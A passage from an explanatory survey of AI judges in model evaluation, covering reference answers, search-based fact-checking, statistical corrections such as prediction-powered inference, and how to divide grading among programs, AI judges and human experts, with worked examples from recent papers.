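The model fixed about as many failures with the first judge's complaints (90) as with no complaints (98). But with the complaints it broke 331 requirements it had previously met, compared with 56 without them. On a sample of 300 responses, three rounds of this judge's advice lowered the share from 85% to 68%.

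That judge had unusually little information, because it saw neither the requirements nor the user's request. In a later test, the researchers showed it the request but removed the requirements, as if a developer had put them in separate instructions that the judge never received. The revisions still reduced the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points.

Revising can also do harm without bad advice. On school maths problems, 88% of the original solutions were correct, but only 69% were after an instruction to revise that came with no advice. After advice from a judge that couldn't see the problem, 85% were correct, and after advice from Gemini, which could see it, 86% were. Claude Haiku 4.5, also shown the problem, raised the share by almost 6 points. A judge's advice seems to help only if most of its complaints are correct, and seeing the task doesn't guarantee that.

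### Questions the judge can't answer

Many questions have no source, so a judge has to rely on its own knowledge or on a reference answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. Financial analysts wrote 160 business and finance questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 responses.

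Five of the models then served as judges. In one task they received a right and a wrong response to the same question, in both orders, and had to pick the right one. The table shows GPT-4o's kappa with the human graders, split by whether GPT-4o had answered the question correctly.

| Reference shown to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had got wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
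| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An answer written by a person | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without a good reference, GPT-4o was poor at judging responses to questions it couldn't answer, and it did worse when given its own wrong answers as references. Responses to hard questions may also be harder to judge for other reasons, but those can't explain much of the drop, because providing the human reference recovered most of it. An uneven mix of right and wrong responses isn't lowering the kappa either, because every pair had one of each.

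Having a good reference mattered more than using a better model. When the judges graded one response at a time, the small Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.63 with human references. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.47 without references and 0.52 with references it wrote itself.

Some of this gain arises because the guidelines told human graders to treat the reference as correct even if they found an error in it. A judge that saw the same reference would therefore agree with them even where the reference was wrong. The judges are also models from 2024, and current models could probably answer many more of the questions. They would still need help with the rest, as with the recent chemical compounds that leading models got wrong.

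A model may be able to write the reference if a person checks it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges had a kappa of 0.69 when given human-written references, 0.61 when given GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed were correct, and 0.46 without a reference. The first two figures have overlapping margins of error, so the difference may be due to chance. Checking a model's answer usually takes less time than writing one, so this could save experts a lot of work.

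### When a reference answer misleads

People need to check reference answers because many are wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked MT-Bench's 40 reference answers for maths and reasoning questions, all written by GPT-4, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but GPT-4 lost a minus sign, got 0 and concluded that there was no triangle, so a judge that trusted this reference would reject every correct answer to the question.

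The researchers also deliberately put errors into good references. The judges' kappa fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 with no reference. It was 0.50 with references taken at random from other questions, presumably because the judges could tell that these were irrelevant. As in the Durham physics study, which also used corrupted solutions, the prompt partly explains the drop to 0.21, because it told the judges that the reference was always correct. GPT-4o still overruled a wrong reference several times, including one that swapped the definitions of two retirement products.

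Even a correct reference can mislead a judge if many different answers would be acceptable. In the news-summary test by Kumar and colleagues, each article came with a summary written by a person, which the judge could use as a reference:

| Material shown | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary only | 93% | 80% | 56.5% |
| Summary and reference | – | 85% | 55.2% |
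| Summary and article | 84% | 31% | 76.9% |
| Summary, article and reference | 93% | 70% | 61.8% |

Also showing the judge the reference removed most of the benefit of showing it the article. Suppose an article about a flood reports three deaths and a closed bridge, and the reference mentions only the deaths. A summary that mentions the closed bridge is correct, but a judge that compares it with the reference may mark that detail as made up. Checking the article would show that the summary is correct, but the judge seems to have relied on the reference, perhaps because two short texts are easier to compare.

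On questions with a single right answer, showing the judge a reference answer helped more than showing it background text that contained the answer. Balanced accuracy was 64.5% with neither, 85.2% with the background text, and 91.9% with the reference answer. Part of the reference answer's advantage is trivial, because a correct answer often repeats it. The share of wrong answers caught is a fairer comparison, and it differed less, at 88.2% with the reference answer and 85.0% with the background text.

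References can also help on more open tasks. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, compared several combinations of judge and prompt with human raters. The combination that agreed most with the raters, with a kappa of 0.746, used a prompt that included a reference. Luck may have contributed, since this was the best of several combinations on a small set of tasks. But the result suggests that the harm references did on news summaries doesn't extend to every open task.

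### Missing errors with the source in view

A judge can have the right source and still choose the worse answer. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, which contains 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries, each with its source. In one pair, both answers correctly name the team with the first pick in the 2015 basketball draft, but the worse one adds a claim about the 2018 draft that the source doesn't support.

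The researchers told the judges what to put first. An answer should decline only if the source lacks the information, then it should contain nothing unsupported, then it should be complete, and finally it should be concise. As on JudgeBench, a judge had to choose the better answer in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. OpenAI's o1 did best of the 20 models, with an average of 55.3%, but its results varied greatly:

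| Fault in the worse answer | Questions | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declines although the source has the answer | 96.0% | – |
| Invents an answer that the source lacks | 48.4% | – |
| Makes unsupported claims | 84.4% | 59.2% |
| Leaves out something important | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Includes unnecessary material | 15.3% | 27.0% |

The average understates how well o1 spotted factual errors. It averaged 72% on the first three faults, and its lower score on unnecessary material brings the overall figure down. Preferring a longer answer whose extra material is true is also a much smaller mistake than preferring an invented answer.

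The 48.4% for invented answers is more worrying. When the source didn't contain the answer, o1 often failed to prefer the response that said so. Training a model on such verdicts would teach it to make things up. This is the opposite of the error in the house-extension example, where a judge accepted a wrong refusal.

Some correct choices also had bad explanations. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o read the explanations of six judges and count a choice only if the judge had used the right criterion, which lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average. Accuracy also tended to fall as the sources and answers got longer, which is another reason to pick out the relevant sentences first. MiniCheck, a specialised fact-checking model, scored 70.4% at finding unsupported claims in summaries, better than o1, but it can't judge completeness or conciseness.

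All these models date from early 2025 or earlier. Judges have since improved a great deal on JudgeBench, so current ones would probably score higher here too.

Such failures may occur partly because a judge already leans strongly toward one verdict. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested how often safety judges changed their verdict when they were given extra context. They changed it less often on prompts made up of words that are common in training data, where that leaning was probably stronger. This is only a correlation, and safety verdicts may differ from factual ones.

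Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern. Without a source, their judge wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer and 54% when it also saw the question. Seeing the question may have led the judge to recall its own answer and treat it as the reference. This explanation is uncertain because the two prompts also differed in wording.

### Fact-checking by search

If there is neither a source nor a reference, a system can search for evidence. Suppose an answer says: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, the second in 1921." Checking it takes four steps:

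1. A language model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own, so "she" becomes "Marie Curie". Here there are five: she was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, she won the physics prize, she won the chemistry prize, and she won the chemistry prize in 1921.
2. The model writes a search query for each claim and collects the results.
3. It compares each claim with the results and labels it supported, contradicted or unresolved. Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911, so the results contradict the last claim.
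4. A program combines the labels. Four of the five claims have support, so the answer scores 80%.

The score depends on how the model splits the answer. If it had kept the second sentence as one claim, two of three claims would have support and the score would be 67%. If the answer were only that Curie was born in Warsaw, it would score 100%, so this method needs a separate check for omissions.

If a checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, an answer with 20 true claims has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The buildup of such errors may partly explain why a search-based check flagged claims in more than half of the original answers in the medical tests by Farrow and colleagues. Search can also return the wrong evidence, such as a page about a different person with the same name, and this can be worse than no evidence.

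*HalluHard* (2026), a test for invented claims in long conversations, compared an automatic checker of this kind with two human annotators. The annotators independently listed every claim in ten responses and decided, for each one, whether the cited work could be identified and whether its content supported the claim. The checker split the responses into more, smaller claims than the annotators did, so the researchers compared verdicts only on claims that both the checker and the annotators had listed.

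The checker did fairly well on those. Its main fault was being too strict about vague citations, such as an author and a year with no title. It rejected some works that people could identify, either because it found the citation too ambiguous or because a detail didn't match. The annotators didn't always agree on these citations, but they agreed that the claims attached to them lacked support. Ten responses are too few for a precise error rate, and the comparison can't show how either side did on claims that the other had not listed.

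When a checker and an annotator disagree, a researcher can ask an expert to decide who is right, but the result may depend on how well the expert knows the topic. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed cases where they and a model had disagreed about the relevance of parts of a report. They read the model's reasoning and could keep their own verdict, switch to the model's or call the difference subjective. They switched more often when the topic was further from their speciality. They may have learned something from the reasoning, or been less able to spot its errors.

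Reviewing only the disagreements also misses errors that both sides made. Suppose a checker and an annotator agree on 80 of 100 claims, and an expert sides with the checker on 15 of the other 20. The checker is clearly better than the annotator, and it looks 95% accurate. But if both were wrong about 10 of the claims they agreed on, its real accuracy is 85%. To find such errors, the expert also has to review a random sample of the claims they agreed on.

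## How can a few human labels correct a judge's scores?

When an expert reviews a random sample of a judge's verdicts, the results can also help correct the judge's overall score. Suppose an AI judge grades 10,000 of a chatbot's answers and passes 60% of them. Experts then grade 200 of the same answers, picked at random. Comparing the two sets of grades shows that the judge passes 95% of right answers (its sensitivity, or recall) and fails 70% of wrong ones (its specificity). The true pass rate, which is the share of answers that experts would pass, is therefore well below 60%.

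### Why grading more answers doesn't help

The judge passes most of the right answers and some of the wrong ones, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

For this judge, the observed rate is 0.30 + 0.65 × the true rate. If the chatbot is right 46% of the time, the judge will pass about 60% of its answers, however many it grades. The usual 95% interval runs from 50% to 70% with 100 answers and from 59% to 61% with 10,000, so the larger test makes the wrong figure look more certain without correcting it.

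Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, used an AI judge called GEMBA to estimate how far apart machine translation systems were in quality. The 95% intervals for these estimates were very narrow and contained the difference found by human graders only about 30% of the time.

The size and direction of the bias also depend on the model being graded. The judge in the example would score a chatbot that is right 30% of the time at 49.5%, and one that is right 95% of the time at 92%. A true gap of 10 points between two chatbots would shrink to 6.5 points in the judge's scores.

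### Correcting for the judge's two error rates

Rearranging the equation gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the chatbot, this is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.65, or about 46%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges.

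The two error rates are only estimates. About 108 of the 200 labelled answers are wrong, so the judge's specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 78%. At 61% the corrected rate would be 38%, and at 78% it would be 52%. An honest interval has to include this uncertainty. If the judge grades N answers, and the labelled sample contains r right answers and w wrong ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

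[O(1 − O)/N + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/w + T² × Se(1 − Se)/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where O is the observed rate, T the corrected rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. In the example, this gives 46% plus or minus 8.0 points. Treating the error rates as exact would give a margin of only 1.5 points. Grading a million answers instead of 10,000 would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

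The 200 expert labels alone would give a margin of error of 6.9 points, so in this case the corrected judge's estimate is slightly less precise than one made without the judge. The correction uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors and does not use the experts' 46% pass rate on the sample.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats using the labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers are right. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The older GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier test.

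Having few human labels also makes safety tests harder to pass. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge's error rates to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the judge flags 90% of failures and 5% of good answers. The judge would then flag 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5% of answers from a model exactly at the limit. With 10,000 judged answers and exactly known error rates, the cut-off for passing is slightly lower, at 12.9%, to allow for chance. That corresponds to a true failure rate of 9.3%. If the error rates are estimated from 200 labelled answers, 20 of them failures, the cut-off falls to 10.8%, or a true failure rate of 6.8%. A model with a true failure rate of 8% would then usually not pass, even though it is under the limit.

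### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, makes better use of the same labels. It takes the judge's average score on the unlabelled items, then adds the average difference between the human and judge labels on the labelled ones:

estimate = average judge score + average of (human label − judge label)

Suppose experts pass 47.5% of the 200 labelled answers, while the judge passes 62% of them and 60% of the rest. The experts' pass rate is 14.5 points below the judge's on the same answers, so the PPI estimate is 60 − 14.5 = 45.5%. This is two points below the experts' figure. The judge's higher pass rate on the labelled sample suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many good answers, and PPI adjusts for that.

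With N unlabelled items and n labelled ones, the variance is

Var(judge label) / N + Var(human label − judge label) / n

The first term is close to zero when the judge grades very many items. The second term depends on how much the judge's error varies from item to item. A judge that always gave exactly one mark too few would add nothing to the second term, because a few labels would reveal the missing mark.

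Suppose half the answers are right, and the judge disagrees with experts on 15% of all answers, marking right answers wrong as often as it marks wrong answers right. The difference between the judge's and the experts' labels is then 0 for 85% of answers, 1 for 7.5% and −1 for 7.5%, which gives a variance of 0.15. The human labels alone have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With unlimited judge scores, matching the precision of 200 human labels would take 0.25 / 0.15 = 1.67 times as many without the judge, or about 333.

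Giving the judge less weight improves on this. Weighted PPI, often called PPI++, multiplies every judge label by a number λ before doing the same calculation. With λ = 0 it ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. At the best weight, and with unlimited judge scores, the number of labels is effectively multiplied by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge labels. Here ρ is 0.7, so the factor is 1 / 0.51 = 1.96, and 200 labels do the work of about 392. The table gives the equivalent of 200 labels for other rates of disagreement, still with half the answers right and symmetric errors:

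| Judge disagrees on | Error-rate correction | PPI | PPI with best weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of answers | 853 | 1,000 | 1,053 |
| 15% | 192 | 333 | 392 |
| 30% | 38 | 167 | 238 |

With a weak judge, ordinary PPI can be worse than using the human labels alone. Weighted PPI avoids this because it can reduce the judge's weight to almost zero. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, even ordinary PPI is more precise than the error-rate correction unless the judge is perfect. For the original chatbot, the margin would be 8.0 points with the correction, 5.7 with ordinary PPI and 5.2 with the best-weighted PPI.

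Results on human preferences are close to the bottom row of the table. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of about 55,000 human votes between chatbots. If the votes were balanced and the errors symmetric, 200 human votes plus unlimited GPT-5.2 verdicts would give an estimate only as precise as about 231 human votes alone. The paper proposes predicting where the judge is likely to agree with people and using its labels mainly there.

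Chen, Lu and colleagues tested the methods on votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes as labels. The intervals were meant to contain the true win rate 90% of the time. In some cases, intervals from the raw judge scores never did. Intervals from the error-rate correction always did, but they were 76 to 96 points wide, which made them almost useless. Weighted PPI's intervals contained the true win rate about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide.

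Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labelled votes, and by the usual formula those votes alone would give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges don't seem to have reduced the number of human votes needed here. Weighted PPI protected the estimate from two poor judges, but it couldn't make their scores informative.

### What goes wrong when comparing models

A team can reuse expert labels from one model's answers to correct a judge's scores for later models only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on every model. The team would measure the judge's error rates on the labeled answers, then use those rates to correct the later scores.

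Suppose models A and B are both right 60% of the time, and the judge passes 95% of right answers from either. It also passes 30% of A's wrong answers and 50% of B's, because B's are more convincing. The judge will then pass 69% of A's answers and 77% of B's. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates on A's answers gives 60% for A and 72% for B, so the correction widens a false gap of 8 points to 12.

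Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case with real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro. Gemma was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
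| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted PPI, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction ranked the wrong model higher, with high confidence. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (Youden's J) was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, where 0 means guessing. The correction divides by J, so a low J magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Weighted PPI ranked the right model higher but overestimated its lead, and its interval narrowly missed the true value. This may be due to an unlucky set of labelled questions, since the method relies mostly on the human labels when the judge is this weak.

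Checking that J is similar for both models is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On maths questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, and the two models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

PPI can also give a wrong estimate when the labels come from an older chatbot. Suppose the first judge, with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.70, had been checked on a chatbot that was right 80% of the time. It would have passed 82% of that chatbot's answers, 2 points too many. Subtracting 2 points from the new chatbot's observed 60% gives 58%, but the true figure is 46%. The error-rate correction would still give 46% if the judge's error rates had stayed the same, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. Fiedler's results suggest that assuming constant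 error rates is risky, so it is safer to label some answers from each model and use weighted PPI.

Comparing two systems takes fewer human labels if people grade both systems' answers to the same questions. Gao and colleagues apply prediction-powered inference (PPI) to the difference between the two systems' scores on each item, which removes much of the variation caused by differences in item difficulty. On six sets of translations, having people grade the systems on different items instead increased the variance of the PPI estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the set. The share of human labels that a judge saves in such a comparison is roughly the squared correlation between the human and judge score differences. A judge can therefore be good at scoring single answers but save few labels when comparing two similar systems.

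### The factor-of-two limit

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's scores can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many answers the judge grades.

The theorem assumes the following:

- Each answer is either right or wrong, and the judge either passes or fails it.
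- Experts label a random sample of the answers.
- The judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.
- The estimate is unbiased and uses only the labels and verdicts, not other information about the questions, such as their topic.

An example with 100 answers shows why the limit exists. The model gets 90 right and 10 wrong, and the judge agrees with the experts on 90 of the 100. It could do that by passing everything, but its 10 errors could also be of other kinds:

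| The judge's 10 errors | ρ² | 200 labels do the work of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fails 10 right answers, catches every wrong one | 0.44 | 360 |
| Fails 5 right answers, passes 5 wrong ones | 0.20 | 249 |
| Passes all 10 wrong answers | No correlation | 200 |

Even in the best case, half of the answers the judge marks wrong are correct. As the model approaches perfect accuracy, the best possible ρ² rises towards 0.5 but never exceeds it, so 1 / (1 − ρ²) is at most 2.

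The limit of 2 didn't apply to the balanced case above, where 200 labels were as useful as 392, because the judge agreed with experts on 85% of the answers and the model was right on only 50%. The factor of 1.96 was below 2 only by coincidence. With a judge that was wrong on 5% of the answers, the factor was above 5.

The limit affects the error-rate correction more. With unlimited judge scores and labels on the tested model's outputs, the correction beats the labels alone only if ρ² is above 0.5. By the theorem, ρ² can't be that high for any model at least as accurate as its judge. If a team has 200 fresh labels for such a model, using them only to estimate the judge's error rates is never better than estimating the model's accuracy directly from the labels.

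The measured reduction in labels is often smaller than the limit allows. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which several judges could reduce the labels needed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and did the same for GPT-4 on MT-Bench. The factor stayed below two in every case except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of pass-or-fail verdicts raised the factor, but it remained below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

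For the newest models, this means a good judge may reduce the expert work from 1,000 labels to 600, but not to 50. The problem is greatest on tests where the new model already does well. If it is right 95% of the time, the judge has to agree with experts more than 95% of the time before a larger saving is possible. On a test where the new model still fails most questions, the theorem doesn't apply, and an older judge could save much more of the expert work.

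The limit can also be higher if the judge's task is easier than the model's, for example because the judge has a reliable reference answer to compare with. Dorner and colleagues extend the theorem to such cases and show that the limit rises from two to four if the judge makes half as many errors as the model, and to 20 if it makes a tenth as many. Correcting groups of questions separately might help too, but in their tests on strong models this rarely gave more than a factor of two either.

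### Learning from several labelled models

A team that regularly grades new models will collect labels for several older ones. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied how to use those labels. They had 14 models write feedback on the mistakes in 366 Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models. AICET, the National University of Singapore group behind the study, estimates in *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* that five labelled sets take about 200 person-hours.

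The judges were lenient. Most passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, their overall accuracy was still high. The worst single-judge estimate of the share of valid feedback was off by 17.6 percentage points.

How much voting helped depended on the voting rule. A simple majority of the 14 judges was still wrong by up to 14.8 points, partly because many verdicts were missing or badly formatted. Repairing those reduced the largest error to 4.8 points. The best panel rejected feedback if at least four judges called it invalid, which reduced the largest error to 2.8 points. All 14 judges missed the same invalid feedback in about a quarter of cases, so no voting rule could have caught it.

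The researchers then fitted a regression based on the same equation as the error-rate correction. For each pair of models, the expected share of feedback that judge j passes from writer i is

gᵢ × sensitivityⱼ + (1 − gᵢ) × (1 − specificityⱼ)

where gᵢ is the share of writer i's feedback that is valid. With 14 writers and 14 judges, this gives 196 observed pass rates for estimating 42 unknowns: one quality score for each writer and two error rates for each judge. The fit also penalises estimates that differ from the human labels. To grade a new model, the team has all 14 judges assess its feedback and runs the fit again, without collecting new labels.

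Without any human labels, the regression was off by 15.8 points. Its 196 observations couldn't fix this, because strict judges can give good feedback the same pass rates that lenient judges give worse feedback. One labelled set was enough for the regression to match the best panel. With five labelled sets, its error on the sixth fell to 1.2 points, less than half the best panel's.

But this comparison favours the regression. Each fit uses five sets and leaves one for testing, so the 1.2 is an average of six single errors, while the panel's 2.8 appears to be the largest of six. The panel also had an advantage, because the researchers chose its four-vote rule using the labelled data.

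The six models also had similar rates of valid feedback, with four of them between 92.8% and 93.5%. Guessing that each model matched the average of the other five would have given an average error of 2.3 points without using any judge. The regression did better, but six models on one task are too few to show that it would work as well for a new model that differs from the rest. The regression also assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every writer, which was false in Fiedler's biology test.

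*Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) describes a related method for finding which kinds of prompts a model handles well. The method learns patterns from judge scores across many prompts and models, then uses a small set of human labels to align those patterns with human preferences.

### How to report a judged score

Recent guidance agrees that a raw pass rate from a judge is not enough. For the chatbot at the start, a fuller report might read:

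> Experts would pass an estimated 46% of the chatbot's answers (95% interval: 41% to 51%). The estimate uses weighted PPI, with 10,000 judged answers and 200 expert labels on randomly chosen answers from the same chatbot. The judge's sensitivity was 95% (88% to 98%) and its specificity was 70% (61% to 78%).

In a May 2026 checklist, Fiedler asks researchers to report whether the score is raw or corrected, which method and labels produced it, which sources of uncertainty the interval covers, and the judge's error rates with their own intervals. A report that compares models should also give the difference in J between them and say whether the models shared a set of labels. If J is low or differs a lot between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of searching for the method that gives the best result.

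The sample of labels should be separate from any labels used to choose the judge or improve its prompt. Otherwise, Feng and colleagues warn, the test may pass unsafe models more often than it is supposed to. Gao and colleagues found that the usual test for PPI can report too many false differences when there are few labels. They recommend a permutation test, which compares the actual result with the results of randomly swapping the two systems' scores.

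These intervals also depend on the human labels being correct. If the experts are too lenient, the corrected score will be too high, and collecting more of their labels will narrow the interval without removing the error. Where experts often disagree, as on the Durham essays, a report should therefore give their agreement with one another next to the interval.

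## How should grading be divided among programs, judges and people?

Expert labels are usually the most expensive part of a judged evaluation, so a team has to decide which answers its experts should read. Suppose a travel insurer wants to grade its chatbot's answers to customers. It could divide the work like this:

1. Programs check whatever has an exact answer, such as whether the price in a reply matches the price list.
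2. An AI judge grades the rest against narrow criteria, such as whether the reply promises cover that the policy excludes.
3. Experts grade the answers on which the judge is unsure, and every answer where a mistake would be costly, such as advice to a customer in hospital abroad.
4. Experts also grade a random sample of the answers on which the judge was confident.

Programs should grade first because they are cheap and consistent. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for testing an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Code handles checks against known facts, and the judge grades a criterion only if a rubric can define it. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine programmers who built automatic checks for a model's output similarly preferred code, in general, for formats, counts and required phrases, and AI judges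 for vaguer criteria. Programs also make mistakes, as the answer matchers described earlier did, so experts should review some of the answers that a program rejected.

A criterion like "helpful, accurate and safe" is too broad because the judge has to decide how to weigh three things. *PReMISE* (2026), which covers how to write rubrics for AI judges, splits it into three criteria. It also suggests capping the total at 2 if correctness scores below 3, which works only if the judge notices the error. The Polish procurement exam similarly fails any judgment with a cardinal error.

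For national exams, *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) suggests using automatic scores to flag essays that are borderline or have high disagreement. People would focus on these essays and still make the final decision.

### Why reviewing flagged answers isn't enough

Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 answers and 500 of them are wrong. The judge flags 400 answers, of which 300 are wrong, and passes the other 200 wrong ones. Experts who review every flag will learn that three quarters of the flags are correct. They would learn the same whether the judge had missed no errors or 2,000, because the errors it misses are among the answers it passes, which the experts don't review. A team that sees only false alarms may also make the judge more lenient without noticing that it now misses more errors.

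A random sample of 300 of the 9,600 answers the judge passed would contain about six wrong ones. If the experts found six, they could estimate that the judge had missed between about 70 and 410 errors in total. If they found none, up to about 1% of the passed answers (roughly 3 divided by the sample size), or 96 answers, could still be wrong.

AI judges can miss errors more often than they wrongly flag acceptable answers. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how well language models respect human rights, three of the four judges did this when checking for violations, whichever prompt they had.

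Some audits oversample flagged cases. *Hippo* (2026) had people check 200 web-agent runs, half of which the judge had flagged as lucky successes. The judge agreed with them on 94.3% of the 194 runs that had a clear human verdict. This design measures both wrong flags and wrong passes, but the 94.3% applies only to an even mix of flagged and unflagged runs. For example, a judge that flags 4% of answers and is right on 90% of its flags and 98% of its passes has an overall accuracy of 0.04 × 90 + 0.96 × 98 = 97.7%, but it would score 94% on an even mix.

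### Setting a confidence threshold

A team can ask the judge how confident it is in each verdict, accept verdicts at or above a threshold, and send the other answers to experts. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set that threshold using a calibration set of items with trusted labels. They start with a very high threshold, count how often the judge disagrees with people on the items at or above it, and use that count to calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, with 90% statistical confidence. They then lower the threshold step by step, recalculating the limit each time, and stop before it exceeds the rate they are willing to accept.

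Suppose the insurer has 400 labelled answers and wants at least 90% agreement on the verdicts it accepts:

| Threshold | Answers at or above it | Disagreements | Observed agreement | Upper limit on disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 97.0% | 6.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 11 | 94.5% | 8.2% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 27 | 91.0% | 11.5% |

The insurer should choose 0.90. Observed agreement is still above 90% at a threshold of 0.80, but that could easily be luck.

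Jung and colleagues tested the difference on summaries, also with a 90% target. When they chose GPT-4-Turbo's threshold by observed agreement alone, it met the target in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Their stricter rule, applied to a chain of three judges ending with GPT-4-Turbo, met it in 90.8% of splits, though the chain left 44% of the summaries ungraded. The models are old, but a lucky sample can still make a threshold look better than it is. In 2026, Li and colleagues tested the commercial judge JEV and found that a similarly cautious rule, using about 100 labels, cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

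Even when agreement above the threshold is high, a judge can still pass bad answers, so a team that mainly wants to avoid this should set separate thresholds for passes and fails.

### What the thresholds cost

Suppose the insurer's chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month. Programs settle 4,000 of them and GPT-6 Astra judges the other 6,000. Li and colleagues measured a fee of about $12.18 per 1,000 verdicts for that model. An expert who earns $60 an hour and needs three minutes per answer costs $3 per answer. If the month's answers resemble the calibration set, the two lower thresholds compare as follows:

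| | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdicts accepted | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Judge's fee | $73 | $73 |
| Experts grade the rest | $9,000 | $4,500 |
| Experts audit 300 accepted verdicts | $900 | $900 |
| Total | $9,973 | $5,473 |
| Expected wrong verdicts among those accepted | 165 | 405 |

Having experts grade all 6,000 answers would cost $18,000. The calibration set adds $1,200 at the start. The lower threshold saves $4,500 a month but lets through 240 more wrong verdicts, so it is worth using only if a wrong verdict costs the insurer less than about $19 on average.

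The judge's fee hardly matters here, since a free judge would save only the cost of 24 expert verdicts. It matters more when a team grades millions of answers without experts. Li and colleagues had JEV judge first and send the pairs it was uncertain about to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of answers, JEV sent 31% to GPT-6, and the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone at 41% of the fee. On two new sets of questions that were harder for JEV, it sent 74%, and the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy but saved only a quarter of the fee.

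A second AI judge improves accuracy only where it is right and the first is wrong. The judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* shared many errors. Chains that started with JEV and ended with a cheaper language model beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even though the researchers chose the thresholds with hindsight.

### When a judge's confidence is misleading

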